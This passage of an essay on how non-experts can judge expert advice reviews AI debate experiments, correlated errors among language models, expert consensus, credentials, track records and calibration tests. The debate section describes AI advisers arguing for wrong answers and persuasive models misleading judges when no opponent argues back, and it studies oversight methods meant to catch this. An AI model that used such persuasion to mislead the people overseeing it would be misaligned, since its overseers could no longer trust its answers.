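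When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared, and accuracy was 78% with debates and 80% with single advisers. The model quoted less than half as much as the humans did, often repeated itself, and was bad at defending wrong answers. A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results from language models. Its debaters, copies of GPT-4-Turbo, drafted each argument 16 times and submitted the draft that a second model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate.

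Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, this time using AI judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, whereas a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate. Persuasiveness seems dangerous mainly when nobody argues the other side.

### How much depends on the quotations

In the same experiments, software checked every quotation against the story, and the judges were told to trust only those that matched. Khan and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving AI judges quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. The judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judges less accurate because the arguments gave the side with the wrong answer more room to mislead. Khan and colleagues accept that without verified quotations a debater could make up another story in which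 the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out, which would put the debater in the same position as the flat-Earther.

Debate may help a judge mostly by finding the right passage in a text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using AI judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. The judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text the judges couldn't see, but debate helped little or not at all when the debaters had the same information as the judges and were only more capable.

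Debate beat a single adviser on every set of questions, but Kenton and colleagues warn that this is a weak test when the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Few doctors are wrong that often. The researchers therefore also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. Judges were equally convinced by right and wrong choices, so for them a one-sided case from a more capable adviser had a likelihood ratio of about 1. When an opponent joined in, the judges became much better at noticing a wrong choice and only a little worse at accepting a right one.

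*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) offers three reasons why a lone advocate helps a judge so little. The judge doesn't learn how strong the case for the other answer is, can't compare the two cases side by side, and is easier to exploit when there is no opponent to object.

### Real questions, and judges with opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, a subject people already had opinions about, unlike an obscure science fiction story. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim, citing scientific sources, and the judges could question them. Accuracy rose from 63% before the debates to 70% after them. With a single adviser,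 again wrong half the time, accuracy slipped from 61% to 60%.

In the sessions with one adviser, a judge's change of mind was only weak evidence that the adviser was right. Judges who started out wrong switched 75% of the time when the adviser was right, and judges who started out right switched 51% of the time when the adviser was wrong. The ratio is about 1.5, the same as for a recommendation from the surgeon who tells 60 of every 100 healthy patients to have an operation.

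*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test with no hidden text and no verified quotations. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The experiments had 507 participants in all, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy went from 41% before a debate to 58% after it, and from 51% to 49% with a single adviser.

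The 16-point gain overstates how much the debate helped, because judges who start at 41% would move towards 50% even if the debate made them switch answers at random. The group with a single adviser could not improve in this way. It is fairer to compare the final scores, which were 58% with a debate and 49% with a single adviser. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They also scored 58%, which Carro and colleagues could not distinguish statistically from guessing. Combining several judges' verdicts, with more weight for the confident ones, gave a better result of 65%.

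| Human judges in | What they could check | Without arguments | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | The story, for 90 seconds | 73% (with quotations) | Not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | Certified quotations | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Cited sources | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |
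| Carro and colleagues | No quotations or text | 41% to 51% | 49% | 58% |

The questions differ too much for a strict comparison down the columns, but judges did best where they could trust the quotations and had time to use them. These experiments were also easier than real disputes, because one of the two answers was always right and the two sides were about equally good at arguing. In a real dispute, one expert may be much better at arguing than the other.

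### Tricks and checks

Even advisers who stick to the facts can mislead by the way they argue. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate between language models about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's case to add padding, jargon or logical fallacies, or to fix the reader's attention on early information. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. They used only four stories, and the effect of each trick on its own was too uncertain to establish.

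In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had AI judges assess answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. The judges saw the problem and the answer in full, and a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the answer and why. In three of five combinations of models, the critic cut the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and when the judge checked what it said, for instance by trying an input on which the program supposedly failed. Judges that only noted the critic's disagreement did not benefit. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no additional benefit.

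Five combinations are too few to settle this, but the result fits poorly with dialectical superiority. The judges gained by checking one small claim that the critic had picked out for them, and they didn't need to know who had answered whose objections. This is closer to direct justification than to indirect.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) develops a theory in which a person accepts an AI system's answer only after checks that the person can carry out. The guarantee depends on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person does the check wrongly. If the first happens at most 25% of the time and the second at most 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 35% of the time and three independent checks at most about 4% of the time. The guarantee also requires that the adviser cannot choose only the checks that a false claim would pass.

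The knee patient can't do much of this, but could ask each doctor for evidence that the other would have to accept, such as a sentence in the published results of a trial. The patient can confirm that the sentence is there and ask the other doctor to explain it, but would still need someone else to judge whether the trial was any good.

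## Agreement among experts, and credentials

The knee patient could ask a third doctor. If that doctor also recommends the operation, most patients would feel surer that they need it. How much surer they should feel depends on how the doctor came to agree. She may have studied the scan herself, or she may have read the surgeon's letter and seen no reason to contradict a colleague.

### What a second expert adds

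Goldman works this out with likelihood ratios. Call the claim H and the two experts X and Y. If a novice knows only that X believes H, the ratio is:

P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)

Once Y agrees, the evidence is that both of them believe H. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one, times the probability of the other given the first. Goldman applies this rule to the top and the bottom of the new ratio, which then splits into X's old ratio multiplied by a factor for Y:

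P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

This factor captures everything that Y adds. If Y blindly believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and the novice learns nothing new from Y. Goldman shows that someone who agrees with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

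Suppose the novice starts from even odds, and X believes H with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false.

| Second expert | Agrees with X if H is true | Agrees with X if H is false | Factor | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 67% |
| Blind follower | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Partly independent | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 75% |
| Independent, as good as X | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 80% |

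The partly independent expert agrees with X more often than the independent one does, but this agreement is worth less.

Two experts are conditionally independent if their opinions are linked only through the truth of the matter, but they will still tend to agree. In the example, the independent expert believes H 60% of the time overall but 67% of the time when X does, because X's belief is evidence that H is true. So frequent agreement doesn't show that anyone is copying. Goldman adds that partial independence is enough for Y's opinion to add some evidence.

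Y can get this independence by working without relying on X, for instance by running a separate experiment, or by starting from X's reasons, looking for objections X never considered, and finding that they fail. Either way, Y had a chance to catch any mistake X made. The patient can make this more likely by asking the third doctor for her opinion before mentioning the surgeon's.

### Eleven against three

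Now suppose that a leader and ten blind followers believe H, while three independent experts reject it. The leader and the three dissenters are each as reliable as X, so each would reject a true claim with probability 0.2 and a false one with probability 0.6. Each rejection therefore counts 3 to 1 against H, and the three together count 27 to 1 against it. The leader's belief counts 2 to 1 in favour, and the followers' belief adds no evidence. Starting from even odds, the probability of H falls to about 7%. A novice who mistook the eleven supporters for independent experts would put it at 99%.

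Goldman's own example is creationism. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not tell a novice to side with them, because he assumes creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions. He allows that numbers may be enough to decide the question when almost all experts agree. When the split is closer, the novice would need to know how reliable and independent each camp is, and usually doesn't.

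### Whether to presume independence

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could presume experts' opinions are independent until they have evidence otherwise. Pollock's general principle is that if we know nothing about whether a factor matters, we may assume that it doesn't. A novice who has no idea whether one expert's opinion affects another's could then treat the two as independent and count how many experts hold each view.

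Goldman replies that a novice can reasonably believe that people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same expert or group of experts, even if they have never influenced each other directly.

I think Goldman is right, and the formula shows why the presumption is risky. Pollock states it for the case where H is true, where it does little harm because two good experts will both tend to find the truth anyway. But giving weight to the number of experts who agree also requires the presumption to hold when H is false, and then a shared textbook or teacher can lead both to the same mistake. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time when H is true, and also 80% of the time when X wrongly believes H, Y's factor is 1.

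*When experts disagree* (2006) accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that his proof relies on an unjustified assumption. The formula does take the leader's reliability as given, and followers' choices can be evidence about it. If ten doctors each compared several surgeons before deciding whose opinion to accept, their choice is some evidence about the chosen surgeon's reliability, but ten more opinions about the knee itself would be much more useful.

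### How the agreement came about

The journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) applies Goldman's point in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, where he advises fellow reporters to ask how the experts came to agree. His example is a survey in which most virologists and epidemiologists favoured a natural origin for COVID-19. The result would carry much less weight if most of them were relying on a few leading researchers and had not looked at the evidence.

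Time also describes three tests from the philosopher Boaz Miller, who notes that researchers can agree because they share a bias or a common enemy. According to Miller, agreement probably reflects knowledge if the researchers hold one another to the same standards of evidence, several kinds of evidence support the conclusion, and the researchers come from varied social backgrounds. The last two are roughly tests of independence, since a flaw in one method is less likely to affect all the evidence, and one group's prejudice is less likely to affect all the researchers.

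A novice can also mistake a few dissenters for a live dispute. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, decided against giving AZT, an antiviral drug, to pregnant women with HIV, and cited a large scientific literature on its dangers. Such papers existed, but the sociologist Harry Collins told Time that anyone able to search a medical database could have seen that most were old and hardly any new ones were appearing. One leading critic of the drug also claimed that nobody had ever proved HIV exists.

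### Credentials

Goldman treats a degree or licence as another form of agreement. Examiners, acting as meta-experts, certify trainees who have mastered the methods and accept the propositions that the examiners consider fundamental. A certificate's value as evidence therefore depends on who issues it. If a sham institute certifies everyone who pays, its certificates have a likelihood ratio of 1, and a novice may not be able to tell its name from a real institute's.

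An honest institute can have the same problem. A school of astrology might fail half its students even if none of those who pass can predict anything. Its graduates would all agree that the planets shape character, because the school would have failed them otherwise. This makes them non-discriminating reflectors of their examiners on the point an outsider wants to settle. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions in the United States valued credentials highly while the evidence for their real expertise was weak.

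Experience is also an unreliable guide to skill. The review *Psychological Insights for Judging Expertise and Implications for Adversarial Legal Contexts* distinguishes "show-it" from "know-it" performances by how visible, measurable and immediate they are. Listeners can hear whether a violinist plays in tune. A jury cannot see whether a forensic examiner has matched two fingerprints correctly, and the examiner may work for thirty years without finding out which matches were wrong. The review recommends more care in judging know-it performances like the examiner's, but novices have little besides credentials and experience to judge them by.

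Credentials are a good way to rule out people with no training, but they rarely help a novice choose between two trained experts, as the knee patient must.

### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is much more optimistic than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) she argues that judging scientific testimony is easy for anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web. She gives four things to look at:

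- Expertise: laypeople and holders of bogus degrees rank lowest, people trained in related fields rank higher, and active researchers whom their colleagues cite rank higher still. Leaders of the field are at the top.
- Honesty: conflicts of interest, plagiarism, faked data and misquotation all count against an expert.
- Responsibility: a trustworthy expert answers objections, submits work to peer review and lets others examine the methods.
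- Consensus: if trustworthy experts agree, laypeople should accept their view despite a few dissenters. If they don't, laypeople should suspend judgement.

To illustrate the third criterion, Anderson imagines someone who denies evolution and says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A layperson can see that this is no answer. But if the denier replied that two of the fossils were reptiles, that would sound like an answer, and the layperson would face the same problem as with the flat-Earther who has a reply to everything.

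Anderson's test case is global warming, where the criteria work well. Scientific academies have issued statements, and researchers have surveyed the experts and the literature. Many Americans disagreed with the consensus anyway, which she blames partly on political values and on news reports that gave both sides equal room. A new vaccine during an epidemic would be much harder to judge, because there may be no reviews yet. The knee patient can't suspend judgement for long, since doing nothing is also a choice of treatment.

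### How American courts screen experts

Judges face a novice's problem whenever they decide which experts a jury may hear. The older American test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), decided by the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. The defendant offered the result of a lie detector test based on blood pressure. The court excluded it because physiologists and psychologists had not generally accepted the method. It required the method behind an expert's evidence to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs".

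Whether a field agrees depends a great deal on who counts as part of it. If the judges had asked only people who made their living from lie detectors, the test would presumably have passed.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law did not require an expert's method to be generally accepted. Trial judges must now decide for themselves whether expert testimony is reliable. They can consider whether the method has been tested, how often it goes wrong, whether it has been peer reviewed and whether the field accepts it. Goldman points out that peer review and acceptance still rely on the opinions of other experts. Testing and error rates instead compare the method with results. Some American jurisdictions still required general acceptance when *Frye's Backstory* (2014) appeared.

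Under a 2023 amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) requires the side calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets its standard. An inside account in *Judicature* attributes the change partly to concern about forensic experts. It isn't obvious that judges can do what the rule requires. Collins and two coauthors argue that judges should find out what the relevant scientists agree on and leave the evaluation of the science to those scientists.

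These rules apply to one witness at a time, so they don't show how many other experts a lawyer consulted first. Suppose the lawyer asks five independent experts like X and calls one who supports the client. At least one of the five will support the client almost every time if the client's claim is true, but also 92% of the time if it is false. The testimony then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.08, compared with 2 for an expert chosen in advance. A doctor's agreement to operate is weakened as evidence in the same way when a patient keeps asking doctors until one agrees.

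A proposed Rule 707 would extend the reliability test to machine output that a party offers without a human expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) describes three years of work on AI evidence. But the law firm Proskauer reports that the Standing Committee sent the rule back for further study in June 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule is more than three years from taking effect at the earliest.

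### Asking several AI systems

Goldman's question also applies to language models, because they learn from much of the same text. Someone who gets the same answer from three models may feel that three experts have agreed, but the second model's agreement adds evidence only if it is less likely to agree when the first is wrong than when it is right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of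 the time on average.

The pattern also appears outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had three leading models forecast the answers to 568 questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed what had gone wrong for pupils in mathematics tutoring sessions and agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with human judges.

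*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors reduce the value of agreement. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer given by most of 100 people counted as correct. In general, k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ carry about as much information as k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent models. Here the correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more like them could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Human panels were roughly twice as independent, although the comparison favours them because people also set the correct answers.

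Even so, the majority was right 91% of the time when the panel of models was unanimous and 63% of the time when it wasn't, so disagreement between models is a useful warning. Asking one model the same question repeatedly is a cheaper way to look for disagreement. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that a model's consistency only weakly predicts whether it is right, and that consistency was most misleading for the most consistent of the leading models.

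Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In one test, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for models from different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8% within a family), and in another version of the test it was slightly higher.

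The table applies these correlations to two invented models that each accept 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. The calculation assumes that each claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and that mistakes about true claims are correlated to the same degree.

| Second model, which agrees with the first | Factor | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
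| Exact copy | 1 | 90% |
| Same family | 2.2 | 95% |
| Different family | 2.8 | 96% |
| Fully independent | 9 | 99% |

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that requires no knowledge of the subject. The user asks each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The check misses any model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, and a well-trained model is more likely to fail this way.

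On some questions every available model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%). This was more than twice as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Some of the 17 may have had a faulty answer key, which would also make every model appear to fail. Newer models may well fail fewer problems, but voting cannot produce the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong.

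For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but this is of little benefit to a user who can't tell which one. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, so users would have done better to find out which model had the best record and ask only that one.

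## Track records

The last of Goldman's five sources of evidence is an adviser's track record, but it isn't obvious how a novice could use it. To count a surgeon's right answers, the patient has to know which answers were right, so Plato's argument applies here too.

### How a novice can score an expert

Goldman's solution relies on the fact that esoteric statements can become exoteric, as the prediction about the patient's knee does in March. His own example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone outdoors in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it is. If someone keeps making statements that novices can't check at the time but that turn out to be true, novices can infer that this person has information or a method that they lack, even if they don't know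 what it is.

Repairs provide the same kind of evidence. Most people can't say what will fix a broken air conditioner or cure a rash, but they can see whether the treatment worked. Goldman adds that the recovery has to be faster than it would have been without treatment. If 85% of sore throats clear up within a week anyway, a doctor whose patients recover at that rate has shown no skill at treating them.

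Some successes are very hard to achieve by luck. A doctor who prescribes the right medicine has picked it from tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon chose among indefinitely many sequences of steps. If an expert would succeed half the time and a guesser once in a thousand, a single success has a likelihood ratio of 500 in favor of expertise.

Goldman also thinks novices who have verified a few experts can extend their trust to others. They can infer that the people those experts train will have similar skills, and they can ask the experts to assess their colleagues. A credential is worth much more if it can be traced to people whose answers proved correct, which is not true of a certificate from an astrology school.

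Novices often can't find an expert's track record. Goldman says that a juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to investigate the expert witnesses. Huang, in *Track Records*, points out that scientists publish only a fraction of what they believe, and that laypeople rarely look up even that.

### How many answers it takes

Suppose a novice wants to know whether an adviser is right 80% of the time or only 60%. Each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 80/60, or 1.33, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 20/40, or 0.5. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, a typical set of ten answers contains eight right and two wrong, which multiplies the odds by only 2.5. A novice who starts from even odds needs about 33 checked answers on average to reach odds of 20 to 1. To tell 70% from 60%, the novice would need about 140.

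These figures assume that the answers are independent and the questions equally hard. Correctly predicting that 33 different shares would rise, in a year when the whole market rose, is closer to making one correct prediction than 33. Huang notes that a top scientist may have a poor record because she only works on extremely hard questions, and a surgeon who accepts patients whom other surgeons turn away may have the same problem.

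### Lucky forecasters

About one in 1,000 people who guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions will get them all right, and those are the people a novice is most likely to hear about.

A forecaster who is right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of getting ten predictions in a row right, about 357 times the chance of someone who guesses with 50% accuracy. If 1 in 100 claimants has this skill and the rest are guessing, a claimant with a perfect record of ten has about a 78% chance of being skilled. If only 1 in 1,000 has it, the chance is about 26%. The novice therefore needs some idea of how common skill is in the field.

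A swindler can deliberately create a perfect record of predictions. The swindler writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a share will rise this week and half that it will fall. The next week, only the people who received the correct prediction get another letter, and the swindler splits them in half again. After ten weeks, one person has seen ten correct predictions in a row and may be willing to pay for the eleventh. Honest commentators produce a similar effect as a group. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, remark that pundits make so many predictions that a few are bound to be right.

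One way to tell skill from luck is to choose a forecaster first and count only the forecasts made afterwards. People chosen for outstanding results have usually been lucky as well as skilled, so their results tend to slip the next time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Mellers (2015) describes forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which the winning team grouped its best performers each year into elite teams of "superforecasters". Their accuracy stayed high for two years. This is good evidence of skill, although working in elite teams may also have helped them.

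Luck can mislead people even when everyone's record is public. Huang simulated a community of scientists who each toss the same biased coin once a round and estimate how often it lands heads. They can all see how accurate everyone's past predictions have been. In one version they form their opinions alone, and in another they also move towards the opinions of whoever has the best record. Averaged over 600 runs, the scientists who listened to others were less accurate than those who worked alone. The community also became much worse at recognising its most accurate members.

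Huang attributes this to a few scientists who are lucky in the early rounds and attract followers, which spreads their mistakes. Opinions then become so similar that track records barely distinguish them. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the expected penalties for predicting 70% and 72% differ by only 0.0004 per toss on the usual scale. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone. The model is very simple and contains no novices, but it gives a reason to be wary of a scientist whose reputation rests on a few early successes.

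### Calibration and the Brier score

Many advisers give probabilities, which are harder to score. If a forecaster says there is a 25% chance of rain and it rains, they weren't necessarily wrong. Over many forecasts, however, it should rain on about 25% of the days when they say 25%. Calibration is how closely an adviser's stated confidence matches how often they are right, and it is perfect if the two match exactly at every level of confidence.

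The Brier score measures accuracy more fully. It counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and averages the squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 to the total before averaging if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) explain why calibration alone is a poor test of expertise. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among days that received the same forecast, so it is low if the forecaster sorts wet days from dry ones well. The table applies this to 100 days, 30 of them wet.

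| Forecaster | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 30% every day | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Says 80% on 30 days (24 wet) and 8.6% on 70 days (6 wet) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sorts the days in the same way, but says 100% and 0% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about any particular day. The third is overconfident and was completely wrong on 12 days, but is still much more useful than the first. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be tested by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone.

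A listener who has the record can correct bad calibration. If it has rained on only 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, the listener can treat the next "70%" as 40%. Foster and Hart prove that in the long run, whatever the weather, replacing each forecast with the past frequency of rain for that forecast removes the calibration part of the score and leaves the refinement part essentially unchanged. This correction would not help with the forecaster who says 30% every day.

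Calibration is still valuable to anyone acting on a forecast. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that people who choose the best action for each calibrated forecast will not, in the long run, regret taking the forecasts at face value. They also show that one perfectly calibrated forecaster can do at least as well as another on the Brier score but worse on a different scoring rule that also rewards honest probabilities. Which forecaster is more useful may therefore depend on the decisions the listener has to make.

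### Passing a test without knowing anything

The forecaster who says 30% every day still has to know how often it rains to be calibrated. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing even that. Their method makes the forecasts match the observed frequencies as closely as one likes in the long run, on any sequence of wet and dry days.

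The method has to choose some forecasts at random. Otherwise an opponent who controlled the weather and knew the method could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry whenever it was 50% or more, so the forecasts would always be badly wrong. The opponent may know the method and all past forecasts, but not the result of the next random draw.

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) sketches a proof that treats forecasting as a game against this opponent. If the opponent had to reveal the plan for the weather in advance, including any probabilities in it, the forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain, announce it to the nearest percentage point, and be well calibrated. According to the minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, a player in such a game who randomises can guarantee as good a result without hearing the opponent's plan as after hearing it.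 So some randomised forecasting method must be well calibrated against every plan.

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended this from calibration to a very broad class of tests. The test must end after a fixed number of forecasts, and anyone who announces the true probabilities must be very likely to pass, whatever those probabilities are. A forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the subject can pass any such test with the same high probability, whatever happens. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones.

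A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also pass a test that requires a Brier score below some limit. If rain is as unpredictable as a coin toss, even a forecaster who knows this can expect a score no better than 0.25. For that forecaster to pass, the limit must be at least slightly above 0.25, so anyone who says 50% every day will pass too. Shmaya later proved a similar result for tests with no deadline for a verdict, covering practically any test that uses only the forecasts and the outcomes.

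### Ways round the theorems

Sandroni's result concerns one forecaster and a tester who knows nothing about how the weather works. Later researchers found tests that work when one of these conditions changes.

Forecasters can be tested by comparing them with each other. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, check whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others said. Suppose rain falls every second day. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, and so is one who correctly alternates between 100% and 0%. But it always rains on the days when the second says 100%, so the first forecaster's 50% is wrong on those days. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is guaranteed to pass this test, and one who doesn't will almost always fail. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that if one of two experts is informed,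 a simple test can identify which one within a fixed time. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a result by Olszewski and Sandroni in which several ignorant forecasters all pass a comparative test.

The tester can also rule out some theories in advance. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) considers only theories that a forecaster could learn from data and then use to predict. The expert must name a date by which they will know enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies, and an ignorant expert can't pass. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) gives the tester prior beliefs about what is likely to happen. The test separates informed from uninformed experts with high probability, but it may reject an informed expert if the tester would soon have learned the true probabilities without help.

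Another way is to limit how much the forecaster can compute. The same survey describes a quick test, devised by Fortnow and Vohra, that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which much of modern cryptography assumes is infeasible.

Comparison is the most practical of these for a novice, who can ask two advisers the same questions or compare one adviser with a simple rule, such as always giving the usual frequency. Few quacks are likely to use the methods in the theorems, which require many forecasts and prompt news of the outcomes. Hiding the risk of a rare disaster is easier, and Foster and Vohra note that money managers can look good for long periods by doing this with large risks. A fund that earns steady profits by betting against an event with a 5% chance of happening each year has about a 60% chance of ten good years in a row, even if the bet loses money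 on average.

### Which fields produce skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein ask when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They had expected to disagree. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as confident about the next candidates. Klein, by contrast, had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options.

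They agree on two conditions. The field must be regular enough that observable signs indicate what will happen, and the professional must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse who looks after premature babies can learn to recognise an infection before a blood test detects it, because there are early signs and she soon finds out whether she was right. A stock trader has no comparable signs, since any public information that predicted the price would already have changed it. A regular field can still involve chance. Good poker players lose many hands, but their skill shows over time.

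Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and bad at spotting fraud, so a record in one task is weak evidence of skill in the other.

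In some fields the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. A novice who counted his correct predictions would have thought him a brilliant diagnostician. Comparing his ward with others might have exposed him, just as Goldman's comparison with untreated cases exposes a doctor whose patients would have recovered anyway.

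These conditions are useful when a novice can't find anyone's record. The patient could ask whether the surgeon routinely learns how patients are doing a year later. A surgeon who sees patients only until the wound heals gets good feedback about the stitches but very little about whether the operation was necessary.

### Tetlock's political forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from people whose work involved predicting politics and economics. Gardner and Tetlock report that some 280 experts made about 28,000 predictions. The average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a rule that predicted more of the same.

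Foster and Vohra's survey quotes Tetlock on ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time. Someone who said 65% for each of the optimists' outcomes would have a Brier score of 0.38, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

The experts differed in ways that qualifications and access to secret information didn't explain. Those Tetlock calls hedgehogs applied one big idea to everything and often called things certain or impossible. His foxes drew on many sources, and said "however" more and "moreover" less. Foxes did better than chance and hedgehogs did worse. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the best foxes' predictions accounted for 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with less than 7% for the worst hedgehogs. Hedgehogs even did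 worse in their own fields than outside them, so picking one for their specialist knowledge would have been a bad choice for a novice.

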